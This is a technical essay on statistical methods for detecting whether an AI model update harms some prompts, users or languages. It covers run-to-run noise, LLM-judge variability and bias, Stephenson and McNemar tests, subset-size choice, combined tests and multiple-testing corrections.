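Most models pick each word partly at random, so their answers to the same prompt vary between runs. Wang calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from testing one set of prompts instead of another equally good set. Only prediction noise matters when judging whether an update made the answers to the tested prompts worse, but both matter when generalizing to other prompts.

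Always choosing the most probable next token removes random sampling but not rounding errors. Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of additions depends on the hardware. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can change an answer. In one run, a model gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same prompt, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model wrote "have" and the rest of the answer diverged.

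Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of requests the hardware processes together). With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a 30-question mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy did not vary. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server may process the same request in different batches at different times, so even an unchanged set-up can give different answers. Serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang can now prevent this, according to *CoRun* (2026). Evaluators who run a model themselves can therefore remove the numerical noise, but customers of a commercial service usually have to accept whatever the provider offers.

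Noise can look like a localised regression. In *Escalate on Failure* (2026), two identical runs of one coding system differed on 4 of 225 exercises, and two identical runs of another differed on 9. In early results, one model appeared better at Rust and another at Python, but the pattern disappeared in repeat runs.

Graders add noise of their own, especially when the grader is another language model. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to pick the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per model. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a question differed from its majority verdict. It took 11 verdicts for the majority to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so graders may be more consistent when one answer is clearly worse. *Rating Roulette* (2025) also found that models often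 disagreed with their own earlier grades, and noted that human graders may do the same.

In a test that concentrates on extreme changes, rare large grading errors matter more than typical ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) had one model grade 312 outputs three times each. The three grades were identical for 69% of the outputs, so the median gap between the highest and lowest grade was zero. But the 95th percentile was 10 points and the largest gap was 25, so a few apparent large drops in quality could come from the grader alone.

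### A Stephenson test for paired scores

The paired version of the Stephenson statistic ranks the changes by size, ignoring their direction. The smallest change has rank 1 and the largest of n changes has rank n. With a subset size s chosen in advance, the statistic is

Σ C(r − 1, s − 1),

where the sum runs over the ranks r of the prompts that got worse. It counts the subsets of s prompts in which the largest change, up or down, is a fall.

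*Matching for balance, pairing for heterogeneity in an observational study* (Zubizarreta, Paredes and Rosenbaum, 2014) describes a family of tests that includes this one. With s = 1, the test is the sign test, which gives every prompt the same weight and so counts the falls. With s = 2, it closely approximates the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is the paired version of the Wilcoxon test and adds up the ranks of the falls.

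If the update makes no difference, noise is equally likely to raise or lower each score. The signs of the changes then behave like coin flips, and the p-value is the share of all 2^n patterns of signs that give a statistic at least as large as the observed one.

Suppose that 40 prompts change as follows:

| Prompts | Number | Change in score | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved | 35 | +8 to +12, averaging +10 | 1 to 35 |
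| Got worse | 5 | −20, −22, −24, −26, −28 | 36 to 40 |

The average gain is (350 − 120)/40 = 5.75 points. The ranks of the falls sum to 190. The sum expected by chance is 410, with a standard deviation of 74.4, so the Wilcoxon value for harm is (190 − 410)/74.4 = −2.96, which is strong evidence of improvement.

With s = 20, the weights are the same as in the 40-user A/B test, where rank 36 outweighs ranks 1 to 35 combined. A pattern of signs gives a statistic at least as large as the observed one only if the five largest changes are all falls. The p-value is therefore (1/2)^5 = 1/32 = 0.031.

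As in the A/B test, s = 5 is too small to reveal the harm. If only the four largest changes were declines and all the others were improvements, the p-value would be at least 1/16 for any subset size or number of prompts.

Large gains also weaken the test. Suppose that one of the 35 improved prompts had gained more than it did, while the five losses stayed the same:

| Largest gain | Rank of that gain | p-value for harm (s = 20) |
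|---|---|---|
| 12 | 35 | 0.031 |
| 21 | 36 | 0.047 |
| 25 | 38 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 40 | 0.52 |

A single gain of 30 points can keep the test from detecting five losses of 20 points or more. The test would also miss the losses if several prompts gained as much as the others lost, because the largest changes would be a mixture of rises and falls. Zubizarreta and colleagues also describe a version that counts the falls among the five largest changes in each subset of 20, which depends less on any one prompt. But in the original example, that version would give the five losses exactly half of the total weight, so it would not detect the harm either.

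Real updates often produce large gains. In the Qwen update that Cacioli studied, the gains were typically as large as the losses and more common, so a paired Stephenson test for harm would probably detect no harm. The test suits an update that helps most prompts a little and badly harms a few.

### When the coin-flip assumption fails

Zubizarreta and colleagues compared pairs of similar students in different types of school. If the study had been randomised, a coin would have decided which student in each pair went to which type of school, and that would justify the coin flips in the test. A paired comparison of AI systems has no such random assignment, because both systems answer every prompt, so the justification for the coin flips has to come from the noise.

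The null hypothesis is that the prompts' changes are independent and that each is symmetric about zero or a positive value. Symmetric about zero means that a rise of any given size is as likely as a fall of that size. A subset counts towards the statistic when its largest fall is larger than its largest rise. Adding a real gain to any prompt can never make a subset count, though it can stop one from counting. Real gains therefore can't cause false alarms, and the test is valid even when the update helps some prompts much more than others.

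Symmetry is easier to satisfy than it may seem. If a prompt's scores have the same distribution under both systems, the difference between them is symmetric even when the scores are very skewed, because swapping the two systems would not change the distribution of the difference.

The problem arises when an update changes the shape of the score distribution. Suppose the old system always scores 90, while the new one scores 92 nine times in ten and 72 the rest of the time. The average is still 90. With 40 such prompts, the scores on at least five will fall by 18 points in 37% of evaluations, and the test with s = 20 will then report harm. If harm means a lower average score on a prompt, these are false alarms at seven times the intended rate. But the new system sometimes gives much worse answers than the old one ever did, and the people who get them may well call that harm.

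The sign test doesn't require symmetry, which is why *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) used it for the graded scores of coding agents. But it only tests whether scores fall more often than they rise. In the 40-prompt example, scores fell on only five prompts, so the test gives no evidence of harm.

Calculating the probability as 1/32 also assumes that the five falls are independent. They aren't if the five worst prompts all ran on one server that broke down while the new system was answering, because the breakdown caused all five.

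### Bias in the grader

If a grader is equally strict with both systems, its strictness cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models graded the same Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and the most lenient and the strictest differed by 219 points on average. Any of these models could still compare two systems fairly, provided it was equally strict with both.

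If the grader changes between the two sets of answers, their scores may not be comparable. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer grading models, and the average score shifted in all five, by as much as 133 points. An evaluator who compares new scores with archived ones could therefore mistake a stricter grader for a worse system. Regrading the old answers with the current grader avoids this.

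Some biases depend on the answer itself. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites evidence that language models tend to prefer longer answers, fluency over accuracy, and their own text. If an update makes answers shorter, such a grader may give lower scores to answers that are just as good. The score changes are then no longer symmetric about zero, and the test may detect the grader's preference for length instead of harm. The order of the answers can also matter. When Yagubyan showed GPT-4o-mini two answers side by side, it favoured the first on 21 of 29 questions.

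Grading each answer many times reduces the noise but not the bias. Sunkavalli found that repeated grading made a model's scores more stable but not as accurate as a second trained human's. Comparing 30 to 100 essays with human grades removed most of the correctable error, including the overall offset, but the model's grades for particular essays still differed from the human ones. A Stephenson test depends heavily on a few answers, so a person should read the answers whose scores fell most before anyone acts on the result. This takes little time when there are only five.

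### McNemar's test for right-or-wrong answers

Many benchmarks mark each answer as right or wrong. The standard paired test for such data, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the prompts that one system gets right and the other gets wrong. It compares b, the number of prompts that went from right to wrong (negative flips), with c, the number that went from wrong to right. If the two systems are equally accurate, each flip is equally likely to go either way, so b has the same distribution as the number of heads in b + c fair coin tosses.

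In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied a one-sided version of this test to models modified to be cheaper to run. They compared each modified model with the original on up to 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, usually with one answer per question. They also tested four changes that in theory should make no difference, such as running the same model again or using different hardware.

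Those four changes still flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers. In the repeat run, 328 of the 331 flips were in mathematics. The flips nearly balanced, and the test flagged none of the four. The table shows the repeat run and four of the compressed versions:

| Model and change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy (points) | p-value for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, run again | 163 | 168 | +0.02 | 0.63 |
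| Llama 8B, 8-bit numbers (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | −1.73 | below 0.00001 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit cache | 453 | 395 | −0.29 | 0.025 |

(The cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them.)

Pairing makes such small drops detectable. When accuracy is around 50% and 10% of answers flip between right and wrong, treating the two accuracies as independent would overestimate the standard error of their difference by a factor of about 2.2.

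The evidence for the 0.3-point drop is weaker than the paper suggests. Kübler and colleagues flagged a model if any of three tests gave a p-value below 0.05, which could raise the false-alarm rate to 15%. Their simulations suggest the real rate is lower, but multiplying the p-value of 0.025 by three to correct for the three tests gives 0.075, which is above the 0.05 cutoff. If the true drop were 0.29 points, their main test would detect it only about 65% of the time.

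One of the three tests looks for a large drop on a single benchmark. With 8-bit weights, the smaller Llama model lost only 0.11 points overall, and the test on all questions together gave a p-value of 0.21. But on GPQA, which contains very hard science questions, 17 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 went from wrong to right. The single-benchmark test gave a p-value of 0.014, which stays below 0.05 after multiplying by three. This evidence is only suggestive, because Kübler and colleagues tested 17 versions in total.

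The null hypothesis of McNemar's test is about average accuracy. Kübler and colleagues prove that accuracy falls if and only if more than half of the flips are expected to go from right to wrong. If an update breaks 100 prompts and fixes 120, the p-value for a drop in accuracy is about 0.92. That result is correct for the average, but it is no reason to dismiss the 100 broken prompts.

The FP8 model flipped 8.7% of answers, at least three times as many as the supposedly harmless changes, but the test can miss this because the flips balanced almost perfectly. Kübler and colleagues suggest that flagging this model would be a false alarm, which is right if only its average matters. With one answer per question, we can't tell whether the extra flips are close calls that larger rounding errors tip one way or the other, or real gains and losses.

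A Stephenson test can't help with such data either. Right-or-wrong answers reduce the unpaired test to Fisher's exact test and the paired test to McNemar's test. With one answer per prompt, all the changes tie. If tied changes get averaged weights, the paired test depends only on the number of falls, whatever the subset size.

### How to use repeated runs

Repeating a benchmark doesn't create new prompts. Suppose that six prompts get worse and four improve, which gives a p-value of 0.38. If ten repeat runs gave the same answers and the evaluator counted each run separately, there would be 60 declines and 40 improvements. The p-value would drop to 0.028, although the evaluator had learned nothing new. Kübler and colleagues recommend averaging the runs for each prompt first. They then randomly flip the signs of the average changes to calculate the p-value. The same procedure works for a Stephenson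 statistic.

Graded scores also preserve information that right-or-wrong scores lose. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, Kübler and colleagues scored answers by their overlap with correct ones. Compression lowered one model's average from 59.2 to 58.2. The sign-flipping test gave a p-value of 0.0014 on the graded scores, compared with 0.047 after they converted each score to right or wrong.

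With enough runs, an evaluator can test each prompt separately. Fisher's exact test compares the number of right answers under the two systems. Its p-value is the probability that randomly dividing all the answers between the systems would produce a drop at least as large as the observed one. With n runs per system, the smallest possible p-value is 1/C(2n, n), which occurs when all n answers are right before the update and none are right after it.

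Testing many prompts requires a stricter threshold, because some will appear worse by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so the threshold for 1,000 prompts is 0.00005:

| Runs per system | Right answers, old system | Right answers, new system | p-value | Below 0.00005? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.00008 | no |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 0.00002 | yes |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.00006 | no |
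| 10 | 10 | 3 | 0.0015 | no |
| 20 | 20 | 6 | 0.000002 | yes |

Even a complete reversal needs at least nine runs per system to pass, or 18,000 answers for 1,000 prompts. With ten runs, it is still the only result that passes. The reliable change index that Cacioli used is far more lenient. It would flag a fall from ten right answers to eight, for which Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.24.

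The evaluator can use fewer answers by working in two stages. The first stage runs all 1,000 prompts once under each system, and the second collects new answers only for the 50 prompts with the most suspicious falls. The threshold for the second test becomes 0.05/50 = 0.001. A complete reversal then needs seven new runs per system to meet it, so the whole procedure uses 2,700 answers instead of 18,000. The first-stage answers must not count in the second test, because the evaluator chose these prompts for their bad results. But a single run may miss some prompts that got worse, as often happened in Cacioli's Llama comparison.

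### When to pool the evidence

Per-prompt tests are useful when a particular prompt matters, such as a question about a drug overdose, or when engineers want examples to fix. They are a poor way to find many small losses. Suppose an update lowers the success rate on each of 50 legal questions from 90% to 75%. An evaluator would need about 280 runs per system on one question to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 0.00005 threshold. With ten runs per system on each of the 50 questions, the average drop would be more than six times its standard error. This assumes that the evaluator chose the legal questions as a group before seeing the results.

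Pooling can also detect harm when large gains would cancel the losses in an average. The update described earlier breaks 100 prompts and fixes 120. Suppose each broken prompt goes from ten right answers in ten to none, each fixed prompt does the reverse, and the other 780 prompts stay always right or always wrong. An evaluator can shuffle the 20 answers to each prompt between the two systems and count the prompts that appear to lose five or more right answers. Each changed prompt has ten right answers among its 20, so a shuffle produces a fall that large about 1.2% of the time. Noise would therefore produce two or three such prompts, but the actual results contain 100.

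This shows that the update harmed some prompts, although McNemar's test and the paired Stephenson test would both miss it. Real gains can't cause a false alarm, because a prompt that improved is less likely to show a large fall than the shuffle implies. Cacioli's shuffle swapped all ten runs of one version with all ten of the other, so gains could hide losses. Shuffling individual answers is a suggestion based on standard permutation methods, not an established practice in AI evaluation. It requires independent runs, and the evaluator should alternate between the two systems so that a temporary server fault affects both.

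For estimating an average change, new prompts are usually worth more than repeated runs. With N prompts and K runs per system on each, the variance of the estimated average change is

(V + W/K) / N,

where V is the variance of the individual effects across prompts and W is the variance from run to run. If the evaluator can afford N × K = B runs per system, this equals (K × V + W)/B, which is lowest when K = 1. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found the same pattern in an evaluation where differences between items caused about 80% of the variance. Repeating every call three times led to errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as a plan that added new items first.

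Repeated runs become worthwhile when evaluators have no more good prompts to add. Wang found that in paired comparisons, the noise between runs is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several runs on a fixed benchmark can greatly increase statistical power. Kübler and colleagues note that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran a 30-question mathematics contest ten times but ran MMLU-Pro, which has over 12,000 questions, only once. Evaluators can also repeat only some of the tasks to learn how much the answers vary. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) used this approach on a coding benchmark and, with the same 1,100 answers per model, obtained confidence intervals typically 31% narrower than those from uniform random sampling.

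Kübler and colleagues suggest saving more runs by dropping prompts whose results never change. They ran the original Llama model ten times on MMLU-Pro and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This cut the benchmark by almost half and kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit compression. The method is sensible for detecting a fall in the average but risky for finding localised harm. The clearest harm a paired comparison can show is a question that the old system always answered correctly and the new one always gets wrong, and this rule would remove that question before the new system had answered it.

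## How should the subset size be chosen, and what does trying several cost?

In the 40-user example, the p-value for harm was 0.46 with a subset size of 5 and 0.0236 with a subset size of 20. Conover and Salsburg's calculations favoured 5 or 6, Caughey and colleagues recommend 10, and a rare harm that accompanies large gains for everyone else can require 30 or more. The advice differs because each recommendation assumes a different pattern of effects:

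| Subset size | Who is harmed | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | A tiny share of users, who tend to get low scores | Unchanged |
| 10 | Many users (about half when the average effect is zero) | Gains of varying size |
| More than about 1.4/h | A share h, who fall below all other users | Large gains |

### Why 5 or 6 can be a good choice

In Conover and Salsburg's model, where a harmed user gets the worst of ν independent old-system scores, the ideal subset size is ν. The cost of a wrong guess has a simple form in large experiments with very few harmed users. A test with subset size s needs

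(s + ν − 1)² / ((2s − 1)(2ν − 1))

times as many users as the ideal test. This follows from the correlation between the two sets of weights. The table shows the result for several values:

| Subset size | ν = 2 | ν = 5 | ν = 10 | ν = 20 | ν = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

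With a subset size of 6, the test needs at most 1.5 times the ideal number of users for any ν from 2 to 20. If the harm is more severe than that, a size of 10 or 30 is safer. The table also shows that a rough guess is usually good enough, since using 10 when the ideal is 5 or 20 requires less than a fifth more users.

Rosenbaum's similar calculations for matched pairs favored large subsets much more strongly. In one case, a tenth of treated people get the most extreme of 1,000 normally distributed scores, and the rest are unaffected. The study's conclusion could hold despite hidden differences that changed the odds of treatment by a factor of up to 1.4 with subsets of 2, 2.0 with subsets of 5, 3.0 with subsets of 10 and 4.9 with subsets of 20.

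These figures measure resistance to hidden bias, which random assignment removes. They also imply how often the largest difference in a subset points toward the effect, which lets us estimate the power of a randomised experiment. To have a 50% chance of rejecting the null hypothesis at the 5% level, the experiment would need roughly 130 pairs with a subset size of 2, but only about 60 to 70 with a subset size of 5, 10 or 20. In the cancer study, the p-value assuming no hidden bias was smallest with a subset size of 5, which fits this pattern.

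None of these calculations covers an update that helps most users. For such an update, a subset size of 5 or 6 can be too small however large the experiment is.

### Outliers and the size of the experiment

Caughey and colleagues based their compromise of 10 on simulations and left a theoretical analysis of the choice to future work. They avoided very large subsets partly because the test loses power when a single unit has the same extreme score under both treatments. An AI evaluation could easily include such a unit, for example a user whose files never load and who gets useless answers from either system. That user's effect is zero, but the user still has the highest badness rank.

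The worst user holds s/N of the total weight. With N = 120, that is 8% for s = 10 and 50% for s = 60. Suppose that s is 60 and the worst user is an outlier who would rank worst under either system. If random assignment gives this user the old system, the new system's users have at most half of the weight, even if the update harmed many of them. Half of all possible assignments give the outlier the new system, and each of those would give the new system's users at least half of the weight, so the p-value is at least 0.5. Because the outlier gets the old system half of the time, the test's power is at most 50%, however severe the real harm is.

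With 1,200 users, the same outlier would have only 5% of the weight at s = 60, so whether a subset size is too large depends on the size of the experiment. Similarly, comparing 20 pairs at a time did not seem reasonable to Rosenbaum in the study of 25 aluminium workers and their matches.

This makes rare harm hard to detect in small experiments. If 1% of users fall to the bottom and everyone else gains a lot, s must be at least 139, and keeping the worst user's share of the weight below a tenth then requires about 1,400 users. With fewer users, an analyst has to accept either a test that points in the wrong direction or one that a single broken account can badly distort.

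### Why the analyst can't simply pick the best result

Trying several subset sizes and reporting the smallest p-value makes a false alarm more likely, because each test can produce one. If an update changes nothing, four independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one rejection about 19% of the time.

Stephenson tests on the same scores are not independent, because they all give high weight to the worst ranks. In a large experiment, the correlation between the statistics with subset sizes s and t is about

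√((2s − 1)(2t − 1)) / (s + t − 1).

The correlation between test results is 0.96 for subset sizes 6 and 10, and 0.43 for sizes 2 and 30. Under a normal approximation with these correlations, an analyst who tries sizes 2, 6, 10 and 30 and reports the best result has a false-alarm rate of about 10%. Trying every size from 2 to 30 raises the rate only to about 11%, because neighbouring sizes give almost the same result. Both rates are well below the 19% expected from four independent tests, but about twice the intended 5%.

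With four tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each test to 0.0125. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate no higher than 5% even if the tests' false alarms never overlap. With the correlations above, they do overlap, so a threshold of about 0.022 would be enough.

Suppose a test that used only the best of the four subset sizes would have 80% power. Testing all four sizes while keeping 80% power for that one requires about 54% more users with Bonferroni and 32% more with the threshold of 0.022. Both increases are smaller than the increase from testing a single, badly chosen size, which can multiply the required number of users several times.

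Rosenbaum (2012), in *Testing one hypothesis twice in observational studies*, makes the same argument for two tests. The gain from using the better test is often large, and the correction for using both is small when it accounts for their correlation. RDocumentation's *wgtRanktt* describes software for this, which calculates the joint p-value of two rank statistics.

Researchers can also choose the subset size on one part of the data and test on the rest. *An Exact Adaptive Test with Superior Design Sensitivity in an Observational Study* (Rosenbaum, 2012) discusses giving up about 10% of a sample for such decisions. Splitting the data this way lets researchers use their judgement without invalidating the final test, but a small part of the data contains little information about the extremes of a distribution. In an A/B test with 1,000 users, half of them on the new system, a harm to 5% of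 users would affect about 25 people in the new group, and a 10% sample would contain two or three of them.

A/B tests of earlier updates may give AI developers better information for choosing subset sizes, without using up any new data. This is only a suggestion, and it would work badly if the next update caused a different pattern of harm.

### The combined test

Kim and colleagues build the comparison of several subset sizes into a single test. With badness ranks, it works as follows:

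1. Before seeing the scores, choose a list of subset sizes, such as 2, 6, 10 and 30.
2. Calculate the Stephenson statistic for each size. Subtract its average under random assignment and divide by its standard deviation.
3. Take the largest of these standardised values.
4. Randomly reassign users to the two systems many times, and repeat the calculation for each assignment, including the choice of the largest value.
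5. The p-value is the share of assignments whose largest value is at least as high as the observed one.

The fourth step corrects for the search by giving each random assignment the same four chances to produce a high value as the real one, so the analyst doesn't need a further correction.

An experiment with six users shows the calculation in full. Suppose that the new system's three users have badness ranks 1, 5 and 6, and that the list contains subset sizes 2 and 3. The averages under random assignment are 7.5 and 10, and the standard deviations are 2.29 and 4.88. These are the highest results among the 20 possible assignments:

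| New system's badness ranks | Statistic, s = 2 | Standardised | Statistic, s = 3 | Standardised | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 12 | 1.96 | 19 | 1.84 | 1.96 |
| 3, 5, 6 | 11 | 1.53 | 17 | 1.43 | 1.53 |
| 2, 5, 6 | 10 | 1.09 | 16 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 1, 5, 6 (observed) | 9 | 0.65 | 16 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 3, 4, 6 | 10 | 1.09 | 14 | 0.82 | 1.09 |

Four of the 20 assignments have a largest value of at least 1.23, so the combined p-value is 0.20. The separate p-values are 0.35 for s = 2 and 0.20 for s = 3. The combined p-value here equals the smaller of these, whereas Bonferroni would double the smaller one to 0.40. With more users and a wider range of sizes, the combined p-value is usually larger than the smallest separate one.

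Like a single Stephenson test, the combined test is valid for the bounded null and gives lower bounds on the number of users harmed and the size of their losses that all hold at once. The calculation stays simple because every statistic on the list is smallest under the same assumption, that the users with unlimited losses are those who score worst on the new system. The guarantee requires the list of subset sizes to be fixed in advance, just as a single test requires its one size to be.

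Standardised values can mislead in small experiments. In the 40-user example, the standardised value for s = 20 is 1.68, and it could not exceed 1.77 even if all the weight belonged to the new system. For the Wilcoxon test, a value of 1.68 gives a p-value of about 0.046, but for s = 20 the exact p-value is 0.0236. Comparing standardised values therefore understates the evidence from s = 20. Kim and colleagues also describe a version that avoids this problem by taking the smallest p-value in step 3 and calibrating it in the same way. The two versions nearly agree in large experiments.

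### Results from the teacher experiment

Kim and colleagues applied the smallest-p-value version to the experiment with 164 trained and 69 untrained teachers. The first row of results shows the share of all 233 teachers who benefited, as a lower bound with 90% confidence. The second shows how many of the ordered individual effects had any lower limit at all:

| | s = 2 | s = 6 | s = 10 | s = 30 | Combined |
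|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share shown to benefit | 34% | 52% | 50% | 21% | 50% |
| Effects with a lower limit | 100 | 167 | 188 | 213 | 210 |

No single subset size was best for both purposes. The test with s = 30 put a lower bound on the largest number of individual effects, but most of those bounds were below zero and so did not show a benefit. The combined test came within 2 percentage points of the best result in the first row and within three teachers of the best result in the second.

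Kim and colleagues got similar results in simulations with 100 units, where they kept the average gain at 2 points and varied the spread of the treated scores. Small subsets gave better limits on the largest effects when treatment made scores more alike, but larger subsets tended to do better when the treated scores were at least as spread out as the untreated scores. The combined test stayed close to the best single test throughout, even when its list included sizes that performed badly.

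This evidence supports the combined test as protection against a poor guess of subset size, but it doesn't cover the case that matters most here, where an evaluator of an AI update may need to find a few losses among many gains. The course and the simulated treatments helped people on average, and the tests looked for people who had been helped. The combined test can find a few losses only if its list includes a large enough subset size. If 5% of users fall to the bottom and the rest gain a lot, subset sizes of 2, 6 and 10 all point in the wrong direction, and 30 is barely large enough.

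Adding a subset size of 60 to the list would help, and it would lower the threshold for each test only slightly, because its statistic has a correlation of 0.94 with the one for 30. By the same normal approximation as before, the threshold would fall from about 0.022 to 0.019. Kim and colleagues say that the best choice of statistics to combine is still an open question.

### Experiments with several languages

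When an experiment randomises within languages, users can be ranked separately in each language. This keeps users of a language in which both systems perform badly from getting most of the highest badness ranks. But the smaller languages then have almost no influence on the test if the Stephenson weights are left unadjusted.

With s = 5, the worst score in a language with 20 users has a weight of C(19, 4) = 3,876, while the worst score in a language with 10 users has a weight of C(9, 4) = 126. The smaller language has a third of the 30 users but only 1.6% of the total weight. A language with fewer than five users has no weight.

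Kim and colleagues solve this by dividing each user's rank r by m + 1, where m is the number of users in the language, so that the normalised rank lies between 0 and 1. They then raise it to the power s − 1 to imitate the Stephenson weights. For s = 5, the worst of 20 users gets a weight of (20/21)⁴ = 0.82 and the worst of 10 gets (10/11)⁴ = 0.68. The ratio between the two is 1.2, compared with 31 under the original Stephenson weights.

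The next step is to average these values over the new system's users in each language and add up the averages with suitable weights. Kim and colleagues compare two sets of weights from earlier work on rank tests:

- The number of users on the new system, which makes every user count equally.
- (m + 1) divided by the number of users on the old system, which makes every language count about equally if half of its users have each system.

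Counting users equally worked better in a simulation with 56 groups of 10, 20 or 50 units, especially for limits on the smaller effects. But the treatment worked the same way in every group, so the simulation did not cover harm confined to one language. With 1,000 English-speaking and 100 Swahili-speaking users, normalised ranks raise the Swahili share of the weight from about 0.001% to 9%, but gains in English could still hide losses in Swahili. Giving the languages equal weight would make the Swahili losses more visible, but chance variation among 100 people would then have as much influence as the results of 1,000. An evaluator worried about a particular language can test it separately, though testing many languages requires its own correction for multiple testing.

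### Combining subset sizes within each language

An analyst with several languages and several subset sizes can combine them in either order. One method sums across languages for each subset size, then takes the largest standardised total. The other takes the largest standardised value within each language, then sums those values across languages.

Combining within each language first lets the subset size differ between languages. A small drop for all Swahili speakers might be easiest to detect with s = 2, while a few disastrous answers in Hindi might need s = 10. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, this method gave better limits on the smaller effects and only slightly worse limits on the largest ones.

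It also did better with the teachers, whom the original researchers had randomised separately at seven sites with 15 to 54 teachers each. Kim and colleagues ranked the teachers within each site and obtained these 90% lower bounds on the share who benefited:

| Method | Share shown to benefit |
|---|---|
| s = 2 | 28% |
| s = 6 | 27% |
| s = 10 | 23% |
| Combined after adding up the sites | 31% |
| Combined within each site first | 34% |

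Both combined tests beat every single subset size. This was possible because the analysis places limits on the effects separately for teachers who took the course and those who did not, then merges the results. A single subset size has to serve both groups, but small subsets generally worked better for the teachers who took the course, while larger ones gave more information about many of the others.

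These bounds are well below the 50% from the earlier analysis, which pooled the sites and which Kim and colleagues present as an illustration of the method. Analysing the sites separately lowered the combined test's bound from 50% to 34%. The 34% figure is better supported because the researchers randomised within sites.

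## How can the harmed group be identified without false alarms?

In the 40-user example, the Stephenson test showed that the update harmed at least one user, but not which one. Testing each user separately doesn't help, because each user had only two possible assignments. Duan, Wasserman and Ramdas (2021) point out in *Interactive identification of individuals with positive treatment effect while controlling false discoveries* that such a test can only give a p-value of 1/2 or 1. To find out who was harmed, an evaluator has to compare many users or prompts that have something in common, such as a language.

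### Tests for groups named in advance

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an update made answers worse in any of six languages. The old and updated systems both answer a separate set of prompts in each language, and a one-sided test of the average change gives a p-value for harm. If the update harmed none of the languages, six tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 26% of the time.

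Corrections for multiple testing limit one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm across all the tests. The false discovery rate is the average share of flagged groups that are false alarms. *A Conformal Selection Framework for Individual Treatment Beneficiaries with Auxiliary External Data* (2026) explains that the false discovery rate suits large screenings, where the aim is a list of promising candidates and a few mistakes are tolerable.

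Three common corrections give different results on the same six hypothetical p-values:

| Language | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.003 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Hindi | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| Arabic | 0.027 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| Japanese | 0.031 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| Korean | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
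| French | 0.600 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Languages flagged | 5 (uncorrected) | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Bonferroni divides 5% by the number of tests and flags only Swahili. Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with the same threshold, but divides 5% by five for the next smallest, then by four, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If the system really is worse in Swahili, at most five languages can be unharmed, so dividing by five is enough. Holm's procedure limits the family-wise error rate just as strictly as Bonferroni and never flags fewer groups.

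The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate. It finds the largest p-value that is below its own threshold, then flags that language and every language with a smaller p-value. Here the largest such p-value belongs to Japanese, so the procedure also flags Arabic, although Arabic's p-value of 0.027 is above its threshold of 0.025. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence, but it applies only to the complete list of flagged languages. If a team reports only the flagged languages with the most users, the share of false alarms in the shorter list can be higher.

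*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) reports that Spotify still uses Bonferroni, even though Holm's procedure is more powerful, because Holm's confidence intervals are harder to explain and sometimes have no finite limit.

### What it costs to test 50 languages

With 50 harmless languages and no correction, at least one false alarm would occur 92% of the time. Bonferroni prevents this by lowering the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. The average loss in a language must then be at least 3.09 standard errors instead of 1.645. To have 80% power, each language needs about

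((z + 0.84) / d)²

paired prompts, where z is the threshold in standard errors and d is the true loss in standard deviations of the score changes. For a loss of 0.2, that is about 387 prompts per language instead of 155, or 19,350 in total instead of 7,750. An evaluator who applied the correction but kept to 155 prompts would have only 27% power.

Most of the extra prompts needed per group come from testing the first few dozen groups. Going from 50 languages to 500 would raise the number of prompts per language only from 387 to about 520.

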